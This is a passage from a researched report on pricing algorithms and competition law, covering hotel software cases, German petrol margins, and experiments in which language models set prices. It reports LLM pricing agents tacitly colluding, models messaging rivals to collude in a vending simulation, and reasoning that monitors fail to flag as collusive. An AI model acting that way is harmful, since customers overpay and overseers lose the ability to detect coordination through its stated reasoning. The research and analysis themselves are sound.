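The guests could not know what hotel managers were thinking, but they alleged that Cendyn had told hotels that if every hotel used the system, they would all gain access to one another's data through the algorithm, and prices would be much higher than if each hotel priced independently. A document containing that offer would be strong evidence, much like the Eturas message to the travel agencies. A general claim that the software increases revenue would be far weaker evidence.

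The hotels argued that they kept the final say over their prices. The judges answered that competitors fix prices when they agree on them, even if they do not always stick to the agreement. Frequent departures from the recommendations could have defeated the claim, but Cendyn's figure of 90% acceptance supported it, though the hotels' records may show something different. RealPage reported that landlords accepted its recommendations much less often, so this part of the reasoning would have been less useful against them.

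The International Center for Law & Economics, another friend of the court, asked whether petrol stations that used the same pricing formulas in Excel would also be a cartel. The judges did not think so, because in their view the guests had described a single decision-maker that collected competitors' private data and coordinated prices for most of the market, which a spreadsheet does not do.

### Whether the two rulings conflict

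| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences together raised prices | Hotels agreed with each other through the software |
| Competitors' private data | Judges found no allegation that Cendyn combined it | Judges found that the guests had alleged this |
| Recommendations accepted | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90%, also according to Cendyn |
| Overriding a rate | Required permission | Required permission; Cendyn discouraged and scored it |
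| Adoption | Over about ten years | Over fourteen years |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case returned to the trial court |

Lawyers disagree about how much the rulings conflict. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls them "largely reconcilable", while Goerlich and colleagues think they arguably create a circuit split. The Atlantic City hotels had told the Third Circuit that the Las Vegas claims were "nearly identical", according to Law360's *Cornish-Adebiyi et al v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc. et al*. They wanted the same result as in the Las Vegas case.

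Arnold & Porter have the better legal argument. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the hotels had agreed with each other, and the Third Circuit did not decide whether the software licences could be illegal without such an agreement. A Nevada judge could follow both rulings and still let a complaint like the Atlantic City one continue.

The difference in the facts is less convincing. The Las Vegas guests alleged that Cendyn's platform "continually trains itself on the data collectively provided by the hotel operators", in a passage the U.S. Department of Justice quoted. That sounds like pooling, but Judge Du did not think the guests had directly alleged that the software combined the hotels' confidential data, and the Ninth Circuit proceeded on the same basis.

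The Atlantic City trial judge had the same difficulty. She wrote that the guests had gone to "rather extraordinary lengths" to imply that Cendyn pooled the data without clearly alleging it, as Kully and Kadoura report. The Third Circuit judges found that allegation in the same complaint. They thought it unfair to demand more detail about private software before the guests could obtain Cendyn's documents. The outcomes therefore depended partly on how generously judges read the complaints, since the software presumably handles hotels' data the same way in both cities.

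### Why pooled data matters so much

Kully and Kadoura see an emerging consensus that a claim of agreement among users of pricing software can survive only if the vendor pooled their private data. The tenants' RealPage case survived on this basis. In 2024 a judge in Washington state allowed a similar case over Yardi's rental software to proceed, and treated the alleged agreement as illegal per se. The Third Circuit judges largely kept to this test but made it easier for guests to meet.

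Giving private data to a competitor is normally a bad idea, because the competitor can use it to win customers. It makes more sense if the competitor shares its own data too and everyone expects higher prices in return. Exchanging data can therefore suggest a shared commitment in a way that buying the same program cannot. The Third Circuit judges said there was rarely a legitimate reason for such an exchange in circumstances like those the guests described.

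But a hotel may send its figures to Cendyn simply because the software needs them, just as it gives its accounts to an accountant. The exchange suggests an agreement only if the hotel knows that Cendyn also uses the figures to advise its competitors. The test also depends little on how much guests pay. Hotels publish their room rates, so a program could coordinate prices using public rates alone, and its users would have a much better chance of getting a case against them dismissed.

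### After the rulings

In March 2026 the Las Vegas guests asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, and it refused on 20 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). A refusal does not mean the justices agree with the lower court. They had no conflicting appeals ruling to consider, because the Third Circuit decided the Atlantic City case three months later.

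In August, Goerlich and colleagues expected the Atlantic City defendants to ask the Supreme Court to review the case. They thought the different outcomes might interest the justices, but that the Court might prefer to wait for a case with fully developed facts or for rulings from more appeals courts. The normal deadline was 27 October 2026, although the defendants could have sought an extension. It is unclear whether they filed a petition.

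Unless a higher court intervenes, the Atlantic City guests can now seek Cendyn's technical records and the hotels' emails. They will need to show that the software combined the hotels' private data, and that the hotels knew this and relied on each other to follow its prices.

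## German petrol stations: higher margins with no agreement found

Four economists found signs that pricing software had raised profit margins at German petrol stations, although they could not see which stations used it or who had sold it to them. The hotel guests, by contrast, knew which hotels used Cendyn's software and could quote its marketing. The working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, became the best-known field study of pricing algorithms raising prices where nobody had found an agreement. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024.

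### Finding the software in the prices

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database within a minute. Apps and satnavs pass the prices on to drivers. According to *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise*, a Bundestag research note for MPs, the government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol and make illegal agreements easier to spot. But the same data lets a station's software follow its competitors almost live. In the two-seller calculation, a high price lasts only if each seller can see the other's price cuts, and the reporting rule lets German stations do this.

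The economists used records from 16,027 stations between January 2016 and December 2018. Trade publications suggested that AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in mid-2017, so the economists looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly. They measured how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to its nearest competitor. For each measure, they tested each week as a possible turning point and kept the one that best separated earlier behaviour from later behaviour. They counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two of its turning points fell within four weeks of each other.

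This gave them 3,323 adopters, more than half of which had changed in the spring or summer of 2017. Stations with a turning point in the number of price changes went from about six changes a day to nine. For the final version, the economists stopped using the size of price changes as a measure and added reactions to crude oil prices and local weather. They then classed about 20% of stations as adopters, according to a summary by two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023).

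One weakness of the method is that a new manager could also change a station's habits overnight. The vendors' presence in Germany is also disputed. A trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been on sale there since the summer, but a2i told the economists that it had never been active in the country. The economists argued that random labelling mistakes would make adopters and other stations look more alike, so the true effect would be larger than their estimate. That is right if the mistakes are random, but not if the turning points mark something else that raises margins.

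Adopters also differed from other stations before 2017. They were in denser areas and had more competitors. To deal with this, the economists used the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted to predict whether a given station would. They reasoned that headquarters often subsidises new technology or trains staff to use it, so a station whose brand backs the software is more likely to adopt it regardless of local conditions. When the share of other adopters in the brand rose by ten percentage points, a station's own chance of having adopted rose by 6.5 points.

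### What happened to margins

The margin here is the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price. At stations without the software it averaged 8.3 cents a litre.

| Stations | Change in margin, 2021 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8 cents (9%) | About +15% |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | No significant change | No increase |
| Two stations in a postcode, one adopts | No significant change | No increase |
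| Two stations in a postcode, both adopt | +3.2 cents (38%) | Almost +40%, including postcodes with three stations |

Where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, the average pump price rose by 4 cents a litre, which is the extra margin plus VAT. That adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank, or about 3%. Drivers would have had trouble noticing, since prices changed several times a day, by nearly 3 cents each time.

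Margins rose only where stations using pricing software competed with each other. Stations with no competitor, or whose only competitor had no software, did not gain measurably from adopting it. If the software raised margins innocently, by predicting demand or tracking wholesale prices better than a manager can, those stations should have gained too.

Some of these results are less certain than the table suggests. The estimate for stations without a competitor is too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as the one at other stations. The data included nearly 1,300 postcodes with two stations, but both stations had adopted pricing algorithms in only about 100 of them. The true increase in those postcodes could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 5.5 cents.

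The result also depends on the calculation based on brands' adoption of the software. When the economists compared stations before and after adoption, they found almost no effect on margins. They had expected this, because stations may turn to software when business is getting worse, which would hide any benefit. But if a brand's headquarters changed its pricing policy in some other way in 2017, the brand calculation would wrongly attribute the effect of that change to the software. When the economists used local broadband quality instead of brand adoption, they found similar but somewhat larger effects.

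### Why the delay suggests learning

After the second station adopted, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after a year. Only the last figure is statistically significant by the usual standard.

The slow rise in margins fits better with programs learning by trial and error that price cuts are unprofitable than with programs that were bad at competing. In the second case, margins should have been high from the start and fallen as the programs improved. The stations' behaviour also fits the learning explanation. After both stations had adopted the programs, the chance that one would answer the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but they did not become quicker to follow price increases. Before adoption, the station that was usually more expensive undercut the other on about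 three days a month, which more or less stopped afterwards.

As in the two-seller calculation, a station gains little from a price cut that its competitor matches within minutes. Something similar had already happened in Germany without AI in 2015, when Shell promised its loyalty card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Two studies found that average petrol prices quickly rose. The economists' main results held when they left out postcodes with Shell stations.

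Fierce competition also produces fast matching, so the matching is suspicious only because margins rose at the same time. The figure for the period after a year rests on little data, since most adopting stations started in mid-2017 and the records stop at the end of 2018. People can be slow to raise prices too. The economists noted that vitamin makers in a 1990s cartel took several years to do it, so managers could have done the learning at German stations. One vendor's claim that 80–90% of station owners did not change its program's default operation makes that less likely. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the research, rated an early version of the study as only "weak positive" evidence but also took the delay as a sign that learning mattered.

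### How two programs can arrive at a high price

The economists compared the stations with a simulation from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. In the simulation, two competing programs repeatedly set prices using a method called Q-learning.

A Q-learning program works from a table. Each row is a situation, here the prices that both sellers charged last period, and each column is a price the program could charge next. With fifteen possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of all the profit that would follow from charging that price in that situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest Q in the current row, but sometimes it tries one at random, less and less often as time passes. After each period it corrects the cell it has just used:

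new Q = (1 − *a*) × old Q + *a* × (profit + *d* × highest Q in the next row)

Here *a* sets the size of the correction, and *d* is the value today of one unit of next period's profit, as in the two-seller calculation. Suppose the old estimate is 600, the program earns 34, the highest Q in the next row is 640, *a* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.95. The new estimate is 540 + 0.1 × (34 + 608), or 604.2. Nobody tells the program how customers behave or suggests that it cooperate, and it cannot send its competitor a message.

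In the simulated market, each product costs 1 to make, and the products differ slightly, so a cheaper seller does not win every customer. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives the demand formula and two reference prices. Sellers would charge about 1.47 if each maximised its own profit for the period, and about 1.93 if they maximised their joint profit. For every 100 potential customers, each seller earns about 22 at the lower price and 34 at the higher one. A seller that cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93 earns 41. It gains 7 for one period, but a single period back at 1.47 costs it 12.

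Calvano and colleagues found that the programs typically captured 70–90% of the extra profit available from joint pricing, so each earned about 30 to 33. To see what kept the price high, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both returned to their earlier prices over the next several periods. Economists expect this pattern from tacit collusion, and nobody had programmed it.

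### Long training, simple markets and bad learning

The most practical objection is that this takes too long. In the simulation, profits barely changed for the first 500,000 periods. If a period lasts a minute, that is just under a year, which Assad and colleagues thought fitted the delay in Germany. But a station that changes its price nine times a day would need about 150 years to make that many changes. A program can reconsider prices far more often than it changes them, and a vendor can train it on old data before selling it. Even so, the simulated delay may match the German one only by coincidence.

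It is also unclear whether the stations used anything like Q-learning. The published description of a2i's program sounds more like software that forecasts sales from past data without experimenting. In theory, a program cannot reach collusive prices if it always chooses the most profitable price for the moment, given competitors' past behaviour. Assad and colleagues replied that software that plans a series of prices could still reach them, particularly where every price is public and competitors respond within minutes.

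Other critics doubt that the simulated programs were colluding. As Lee explains, Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) showed that high prices can come from too little experimentation. A program may settle on a high price because it stopped trying lower ones before finding that they were more profitable. The best reply is that the programs retaliated after a forced price cut, which a program that was merely stuck would have no particular reason to do. But that reply applies to the programs Calvano and colleagues tested, not to whatever software the German stations were running.

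Customers pay the same whether a high price comes from bad learning or from retaliation. A price caused by bad learning may fall without intervention, because a seller with a better program can profit by undercutting, whereas under retaliation neither seller gains by switching to a program that undercuts.

Later simulations have made Q-learning look less typical. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), only one kind of program, called UCB, reached prices above the competitive level, and only when both sellers used it. UCB favours options it has not yet tried much. Prices were rarely high when the sellers used different programs.

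Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran a tougher test with identical products, so that the cheapest seller took every customer. They tried all 28 pairings of seven standard learning programs, not including Q-learning. After ten million periods, 25 pairings had reached competitive prices. Two copies of UCB again stayed near the maximum price. But when neither program calculated what it would have earned at other prices, a typical market took 600,000 periods to become competitive, and customers would have overpaid in the meantime.

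The UCB result is the most worrying one for cases where firms share an adviser, because both sellers ran the same program. Two copies of most other programs competed normally, so using the same software is not enough by itself to keep prices high.

People may also refuse to leave pricing to a program. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm, and fewer did so as they gained experience. Prices were higher at first among those who could hand over pricing completely, but the difference did not last. The researchers regarded this as a minimum estimate of the danger, since real firms would be more willing to use software they believed to be profitable.

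### Higher prices without retaliation

Software can also raise prices in real markets when some sellers update their prices faster than others. Brown and MacKay (2023) modelled this in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. Suppose one online pharmacy updates its prices every hour and another once a week. The slower one knows that the faster one will undercut any price it sets almost at once, so it has little reason to cut. Both then charge more than they would if both updated weekly, even though they have no agreement and no plan to punish each other.

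Assad and colleagues thought this explanation fit online sales of cold medicine well, but not German petrol. If it applied to petrol, margins should have risen where only one of two stations had the software. They found no significant change in margins at stations without the software after their competitor adopted it. According to Lee, Musolff (2022) found repricing patterns on Amazon that look more like tacit collusion.

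The field evidence therefore supports at least two explanations for the higher margins, and neither requires an agreement. This makes it harder to infer an agreement from high prices, even when software clearly caused them.

### What the authorities did

No authority is known to have brought a case over the stations' software. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, opened a broad inquiry into fuel prices after they rose sharply in 2022, following Russia's attack on Ukraine. It announced the results in *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025), reporting that stations had changed prices four or five times a day in 2014 and 18 times a day by early 2024, and that drivers had become less likely to fill up while prices were low. The authority suggested studying the frequent changes further but did not mention pricing algorithms in the announcement.

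The Bundeskartellamt (2025) turned next to wholesalers in March 2025, using for the first time a new power to impose measures on a market where competition has seriously and persistently broken down. The power could in principle deal with tacit collusion, because it targets the state of the market. But a court in Düsseldorf halted the investigation, according to the law firm SZA's *Client Briefing Antitrust* (2026). By June 2026 the authority had also opened proceedings against every German refinery, its president said in an interview in n-tv's *Bundeskartellamt* (2026). A month later two refinery operators were fighting its demands for information in court, according to n-tv's *Deutsche Ölkonzerne stemmen sich gegen das Kartellamt* (2026).

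Parliament considered petrol prices in March 2026, after the war in Iran made fuel more expensive. The government proposed adopting an Austrian rule that lets stations raise prices only at a fixed time but cut them at any time. Tomaso Duso, who chairs an expert commission advising the government on competition, supported the rule for petrol stations. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Professor Tomaso Duso für die öffentliche Anhörung* (2026), he also warned that the structure of the wholesale market could favour tacit coordination without any provable illegal agreement.

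The rule has since become law, but it may not do much about software that matches price cuts. A station that cuts its price now cannot raise it again until the next permitted increase, and neither can a competitor that matches the cut. That could keep prices low for the rest of the day, or it could make stations more reluctant to cut. Rengier and Preetz (2026) report similarly mixed findings from studies of Austria in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*. Some studies found benefits for drivers, others found higher margins for oil companies, and a recent one found no significant effect on prices.

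### Why the pattern was not a case

Article 101 requires an agreement or a concerted practice. The economists had evidence of neither, and stated in a disclaimer that they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand. Clark and Ershov added that in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not break competition law, even if tacit collusion follows.

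An investigator would also have had trouble identifying a defendant. The 38% increase is an average over about 100 postcodes, and it does not show that the two stations in any one postcode did anything unusual. Some pairs labelled as adopters may never have bought the software. Exchanging prices privately might have been an offence, but the stations had no need to do so because the law required them to publish every price. There was also no equivalent of GB eye or 700LT to hand over emails. If the programs had learned to match price cuts without being told to, there may have been no such emails and nothing for anyone to confess.

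For a shared adviser, the most important missing fact is which stations used which program. If two competing stations had the same vendor, and that vendor used each station's private sales figures to set the other's prices, their situation might have been much like that of the Atlantic City hotels. If they had bought different programs that learned separately, an investigator would have had only their parallel prices as evidence. Assad and colleagues could not tell these situations apart, and they urged competition authorities to take a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use.

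## Experiments with language models that set prices

Assad and colleagues could not see which German stations ran which software. In a simulated market, the researcher chooses the software and can compare competitors that use the same program with competitors that don't. Since 2024, economists have run such tests with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which take written instructions and reply in text. A firm can use one to set prices immediately, without the hundreds of thousands of practice rounds that Q-learning needs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) report in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted generative AI pricing tools. Later experiments were modelled on the one in that paper.

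### Two sellers and one worked round

The experiment uses the same simulated market as the Q-learning studies. Each unit costs 1 to make. For every 100 potential customers, a seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells

100 × e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) + e^((2 − *r*)/0.25) + 1]

units. The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither. As before, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the price that maximises joint profit, the monopoly price, is about 1.93.

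A separate copy of the model runs each firm. Every round it receives a goal, the unit cost, a price it should not exceed, and a record of the last 100 rounds with both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. It also gets the notes it wrote for itself in the previous round, since it has no other memory. It then writes out its reasoning, new notes and a price. Nobody gives it the demand formula or tells it that its rival is a computer, and the two copies cannot message each other.

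Suppose both sellers charged 1.80 last round, and each sold 41 units and earned 32.7. Seller A follows a suggestion in its notes and cuts its price to 1.60, while seller B stays at 1.80. A sells 61 units and earns 36.3. B sells 27 and earns 21.8, and its next prompt shows both the lost profit and A's new price. If B now matches 1.60, each earns 27.2. A gained 3.7 in one round but loses 5.4 in every round that both charge 1.60, so the price cut was a good idea only if B is slow to react.

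### A few words in the instructions

Fish and colleagues ran this market with GPT-4 under two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. Both prompts told the model that its top priority was long-run profit. The profit prompt repeated this and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

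Prices ended above the competitive level with either prompt. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The profit prompt produced clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits close to a monopolist's. Models with the profit prompt also answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more, so a lack of that knowledge doesn't explain their higher prices.

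Another version told the model to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In theory, impatience makes undercutting more attractive, but the average price hardly changed, and price wars came up more often in the models' notes. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future at all, even to play it down, made the model think about it more.

They repeated the profit prompt in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer, and got an average of 1.79. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the original instructions with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive level, but the average fell below that level with the undercutting prompt. The evidence that wording affects prices therefore seems stronger than the evidence that any language model will price high.

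A shopkeeper would have trouble predicting this behavior. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the reply was no, with a recommendation to set prices independently.

### Fear of a price war

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' notes mentioned a price war, nearly all as something to avoid. To test whether such sentences affected prices or merely accompanied them, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations to an early round, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked for a new price. The new price was 0.039 higher on average. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. The changes from these single sentences were small, but they show that what the model writes can influence the prices it sets.

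The models were less aggressive towards a rival that did cut its price. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, models with the profit prompt cut theirs by about 0.01 in the next round, and models with the undercutting prompt cut theirs by much less. Even if A's cut to 1.60 had been permanent, the estimates for the profit prompt imply that B would have lowered its price only to about 1.76. A would then have earned 34.7 a round, still more than the 32.7 it started with.

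These figures suggest that undercutting would have been profitable, and that prices stayed high partly because the models predicted retaliation that mostly did not occur. The estimates average over ordinary price movements, so a large, deliberate cut might have drawn a stronger response. But a seller willing to test its rival could apparently have earned more, which matters once competitors stop using identical models.

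### What copies of one model have in common

Firms that don't talk still need a way to reach a common price, and copies of one model may start at the same price. In Lee's experiment with four sellers, every seller run by Google's Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 and every seller run by Anthropic's Claude opened at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each. The sellers had no history to go on and could not consult each other. Opening prices from DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT varied.

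Sellers that use the same model should also find it easier to predict how a rival will respond, since the rival reasons in the same way. Lee therefore expected markets with different models to be more competitive, and tested this with the cheapest current model from each of the four companies. Lee ran eleven combinations 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run. The table shows eight of them. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. "Extra profit" is what the sellers earned above the competitive level, as a share of what perfect joint pricing would have added.

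| Four sellers | Average price | Extra profit captured | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
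| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The choice of model mattered more than whether the sellers shared it. Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less profitable than single-model markets, and the most profitable combination was a mixed one. Only the market with four different models stood out as more competitive than the single-model average. Most of the differences between individual mixtures lose statistical significance once Lee corrects for having made seven comparisons.

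In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found something similar in markets where two firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. According to Lee's summary, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Sellers that share a model can also make the same mistake. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the sellers settled at their opening price of 3.00, which is so far above the monopoly price that each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The models' output described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Four different advisers would have been unlikely to make the same error at once, and any seller that charged less would have taken most of the customers. The all-GPT sellers also overcharged, but they did so by gradually following one another's prices over the full 200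 rounds.

The Claude markets also settled quickly, within 10 to 15 rounds. A petrol station that changes its price nine times a day would make that many changes in under two days.

Copies of a model could in principle influence one another through training, if the developer used one client's conversations to improve the version that advises another client. Fish and colleagues prevented this in their experiments by keeping their queries out of the training data, and left open whether it is a realistic worry.

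### Who leads and who profits

In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to push prices up, and its rivals benefited. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The six-cent difference let the DeepSeek sellers capture 87% of the extra profit available to them, while the Gemini sellers captured 59%. The six pairings produced a consistent ranking, in which DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

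The cheaper sellers kept their advantage because the others rarely punished them. During the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude responded to about half of new undercuts by cutting their own prices. Later they did so only about one time in five, so a rival that settled slightly below them could stay there. Economists have long described similar markets among human firms, where a leader keeps the price up and its followers take the sales.

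Even a difference in instructions can have this effect. When Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 seller the profit prompt and its rival the undercutting prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. So firms that rely on these models have a reason to choose a different model from their competitors, or to tell theirs to undercut. If one adviser served every firm and reasoned the same way for each, no firm that raised its price would lose profit to a rival that charged less.

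### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that high prices need sellers who are alike in other ways too. They start from a version of the two-seller calculation. Take the figures from the Q-learning market: each seller earns 34 at the joint price, an undercutter earns 41 once, and both earn 22 after competition returns. If the rival always notices a cut, a seller leaves the price alone when *d*, its value today for one unit of next period's profit, is at least

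(41 − 34) ÷ (41 − 22) = 0.37.

If the rival notices only one cut in ten, the expected punishment shrinks and *d* has to be at least

(41 − 34) ÷ [(41 − 34) + 0.1 × (34 − 22)] = 0.85.

Both sellers have to pass, so the arrangement should fail if either one is impatient or can't see what its rival charges. Keppo and colleagues tested this mainly with a small open model from DeepSeek, running each pairing ten times, and repeated the main tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The instructions set *d* at 0.95 for patient sellers and at zero for impatient ones.

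| Two sellers | DeepSeek, average price | GPT-5-mini, average price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| One cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| A larger and a smaller version | 1.78 | Not tested |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 1.51–1.58 | Not tested |

The DeepSeek results support the theory. Differences in patience or information brought prices most of the way down to the competitive level. A difference in model size had little effect, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one. When the language model competed with a Q-learning algorithm, it repeatedly tried to establish a steady price, but the algorithm's price kept jumping.

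The GPT-5-mini results are evidence against the idea that collusion is fragile. The model's prices also fell when the sellers differed in patience, but only from 2.31, far above the monopoly price, to 2.00, slightly above it. By the demand formula, two sellers earn about 24 each at 2.31 and about 33 each at 2.00, so the difference in patience raised their profits to near those of a perfect cartel.

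Adding sellers also lowered DeepSeek's prices, but even five sellers did not bring them down to the competitive level. The average price was 2.00 with three sellers, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. Keppo and colleagues report these as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price, but they used the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, in all three cases. The competitive price falls as sellers join, to 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and about 1.31 with five. Measured against those figures, DeepSeek's prices were roughly 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive price.

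Keppo and colleagues see their result on information as support for the government's case against RealPage. The support is indirect, since the disadvantaged seller lacked only its rival's past prices, which are public in many markets. The experiment did not include private data like the leasing records that RealPage pooled from landlords.

### What brought prices down

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to collude, but results on whether this works are mixed. Given such an instruction, GPT-5-mini charged between 1.03 and 1.05, barely above cost, in three of four pairings. Garra's warning lowered DeepSeek's prices but left them above the competitive level. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no reliable improvement from a written ban on collusion. The models, wording and markets all differed, so the conflict between these results is hard to resolve. Where the instruction did work,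 it pushed prices too low for a firm to keep using it, since a seller earns about 2 a round at 1.04, compared with 22 at the competitive price.

Interventions that changed the sellers' earnings worked better. Garra deducted expected damages from each seller's profit, in proportion to the overcharge. In the worked round, a price of 1.80 is 0.33 above the competitive price, which on 41 units is an overcharge of 13.5. With a one-in-three chance of paying three times that sum, the expected damages are also 13.5, and the seller keeps 19.2, less than it would earn by competing. A fixed fine would not have the same effect, because it does not rise with the price. Deducting damages brought prices under the profit prompt close to the competitive level, and the gap between the two prompts was no longer significant. Adding a third seller that entered the market at random had a stronger effect, pushing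 prices below the competitive level for a market with such an entrant.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a supervisor to a simulated market. One program looked for signs of coordination in the public results, and another imposed penalties from a list published in advance. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Outside a simulation, a supervisor would first have to work out what the competitive outcome was, and the parties to a cartel case usually dispute that.

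How a firm connects the model to its market can matter as much as any rule. Bichler and colleagues tested sellers of identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Models that saw all past prices, including their rival's, and chose one price each round could keep prices high. Models that saw only a summary of their own profits, and updated a range of possible prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

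### What the models wrote about it

Unlike a Q-learning table, a language model produces an account of its reasoning that an investigator could read. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) examined whether that account reveals collusion. They tested nine models in markets with two sellers and eight of those models in markets with three. (This is a different Lee from the one who ran the four-model markets.)

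For the two-seller markets, Lee and Park had another language model list the causes each seller mentioned in its reasoning, such as the rival's price affecting its own. They then ran statistical tests on the price record to find which of these causes helped predict prices. They judged the reasoning more accurate the more closely the two lists matched. They also checked whether sellers that wrote about cooperating or competing went on to price that way.

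Across the nine models, the accuracy of a model's explanations had no clear relationship with collusion, so a low accuracy score did not serve as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 98% of the extra profit and had one of the lower scores, but GPT-5 captured 56% and had the highest score. Several models with low scores charged less than the competitive price.

Lee and Park claim in their subtitle that monitoring the models' reasoning "cannot detect" collusion. This goes further than their experiment, which did not test whether a careful reader could pick out the collusive runs from the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, wrote that it meant to cooperate and then did so, which would have given anyone who read its reasoning good grounds for suspicion. Lee and Park acknowledge this, but argue that nothing in the accuracy scores would have prompted an investigator to look.

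Such a reader would still miss some markets with prices above the competitive level and suspect some competitive ones. Mistral 7B, a small open model, captured 18% of the extra profit in two-seller markets without using any cooperative language. In the four-seller experiment, Lee found words such as "collude" or "collusion" in 34% of DeepSeek's notes, more than for any other model, although the all-DeepSeek markets were fairly competitive. Half of those markets settled near the competitive price, and the models described even that as tacit collusion. Such words almost never appeared in GPT's notes, but the all-GPT markets had the highest prices.

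A model's written reasoning is therefore a reason to examine its prices, but weak evidence by itself. A private note about avoiding a price war also differs from GB eye's emails to Trod, because the rival never receives it.

### When the models can talk

Most of these experiments deliberately prevented communication. Fish and colleagues mention an exception, published in 2026 by Andon Labs, which runs simulated vending businesses with AI managers. In that test, the models could communicate with their competitors and did so to collude. This is much closer to the poster cartel than to tacit collusion, with software in place of the two men who wrote the emails. The result also suggests that experiments without messages may understate how much such models would collude in a business where they can send email.

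### From setting prices to giving advice

In all these markets, the model's decision took effect automatically. An adviser only makes recommendations, which people may ignore. RealPage's landlords ignored more than half of the recommendations they received. Some commercial products are partly automatic. Bichler and colleagues describe an AI agent for online shops that prepares a price change and waits for someone to approve it.

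In mixed markets, two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop most markets from settling, and a manager who often overrides the advice to try a lower price might have the same effect. But the manager also reads the adviser's reasons. If a sentence about price wars can raise a model's price, a well-argued paragraph might raise a person's, especially when every competitor is reading a similar one. The pricing experiments don't show which effect is stronger, because they didn't include human managers who had to be persuaded.

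The experiments also leave out information about rivals' plans, which a shared adviser might have. Each copy of the model was given its own firm's sales and, at most, the prices its rivals had already charged. A service that kept its clients' plans in one place could have access to the prices a competitor intended to charge next month.

An AI adviser would also give advice on more than prices. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used as their starting point, language models ran two firms and decided how much of two products to make. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. Without exchanging any messages, each firm withdrew from the product its rival made more cheaply, leaving the rival with most of that market.

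## New laws on shared pricing algorithms

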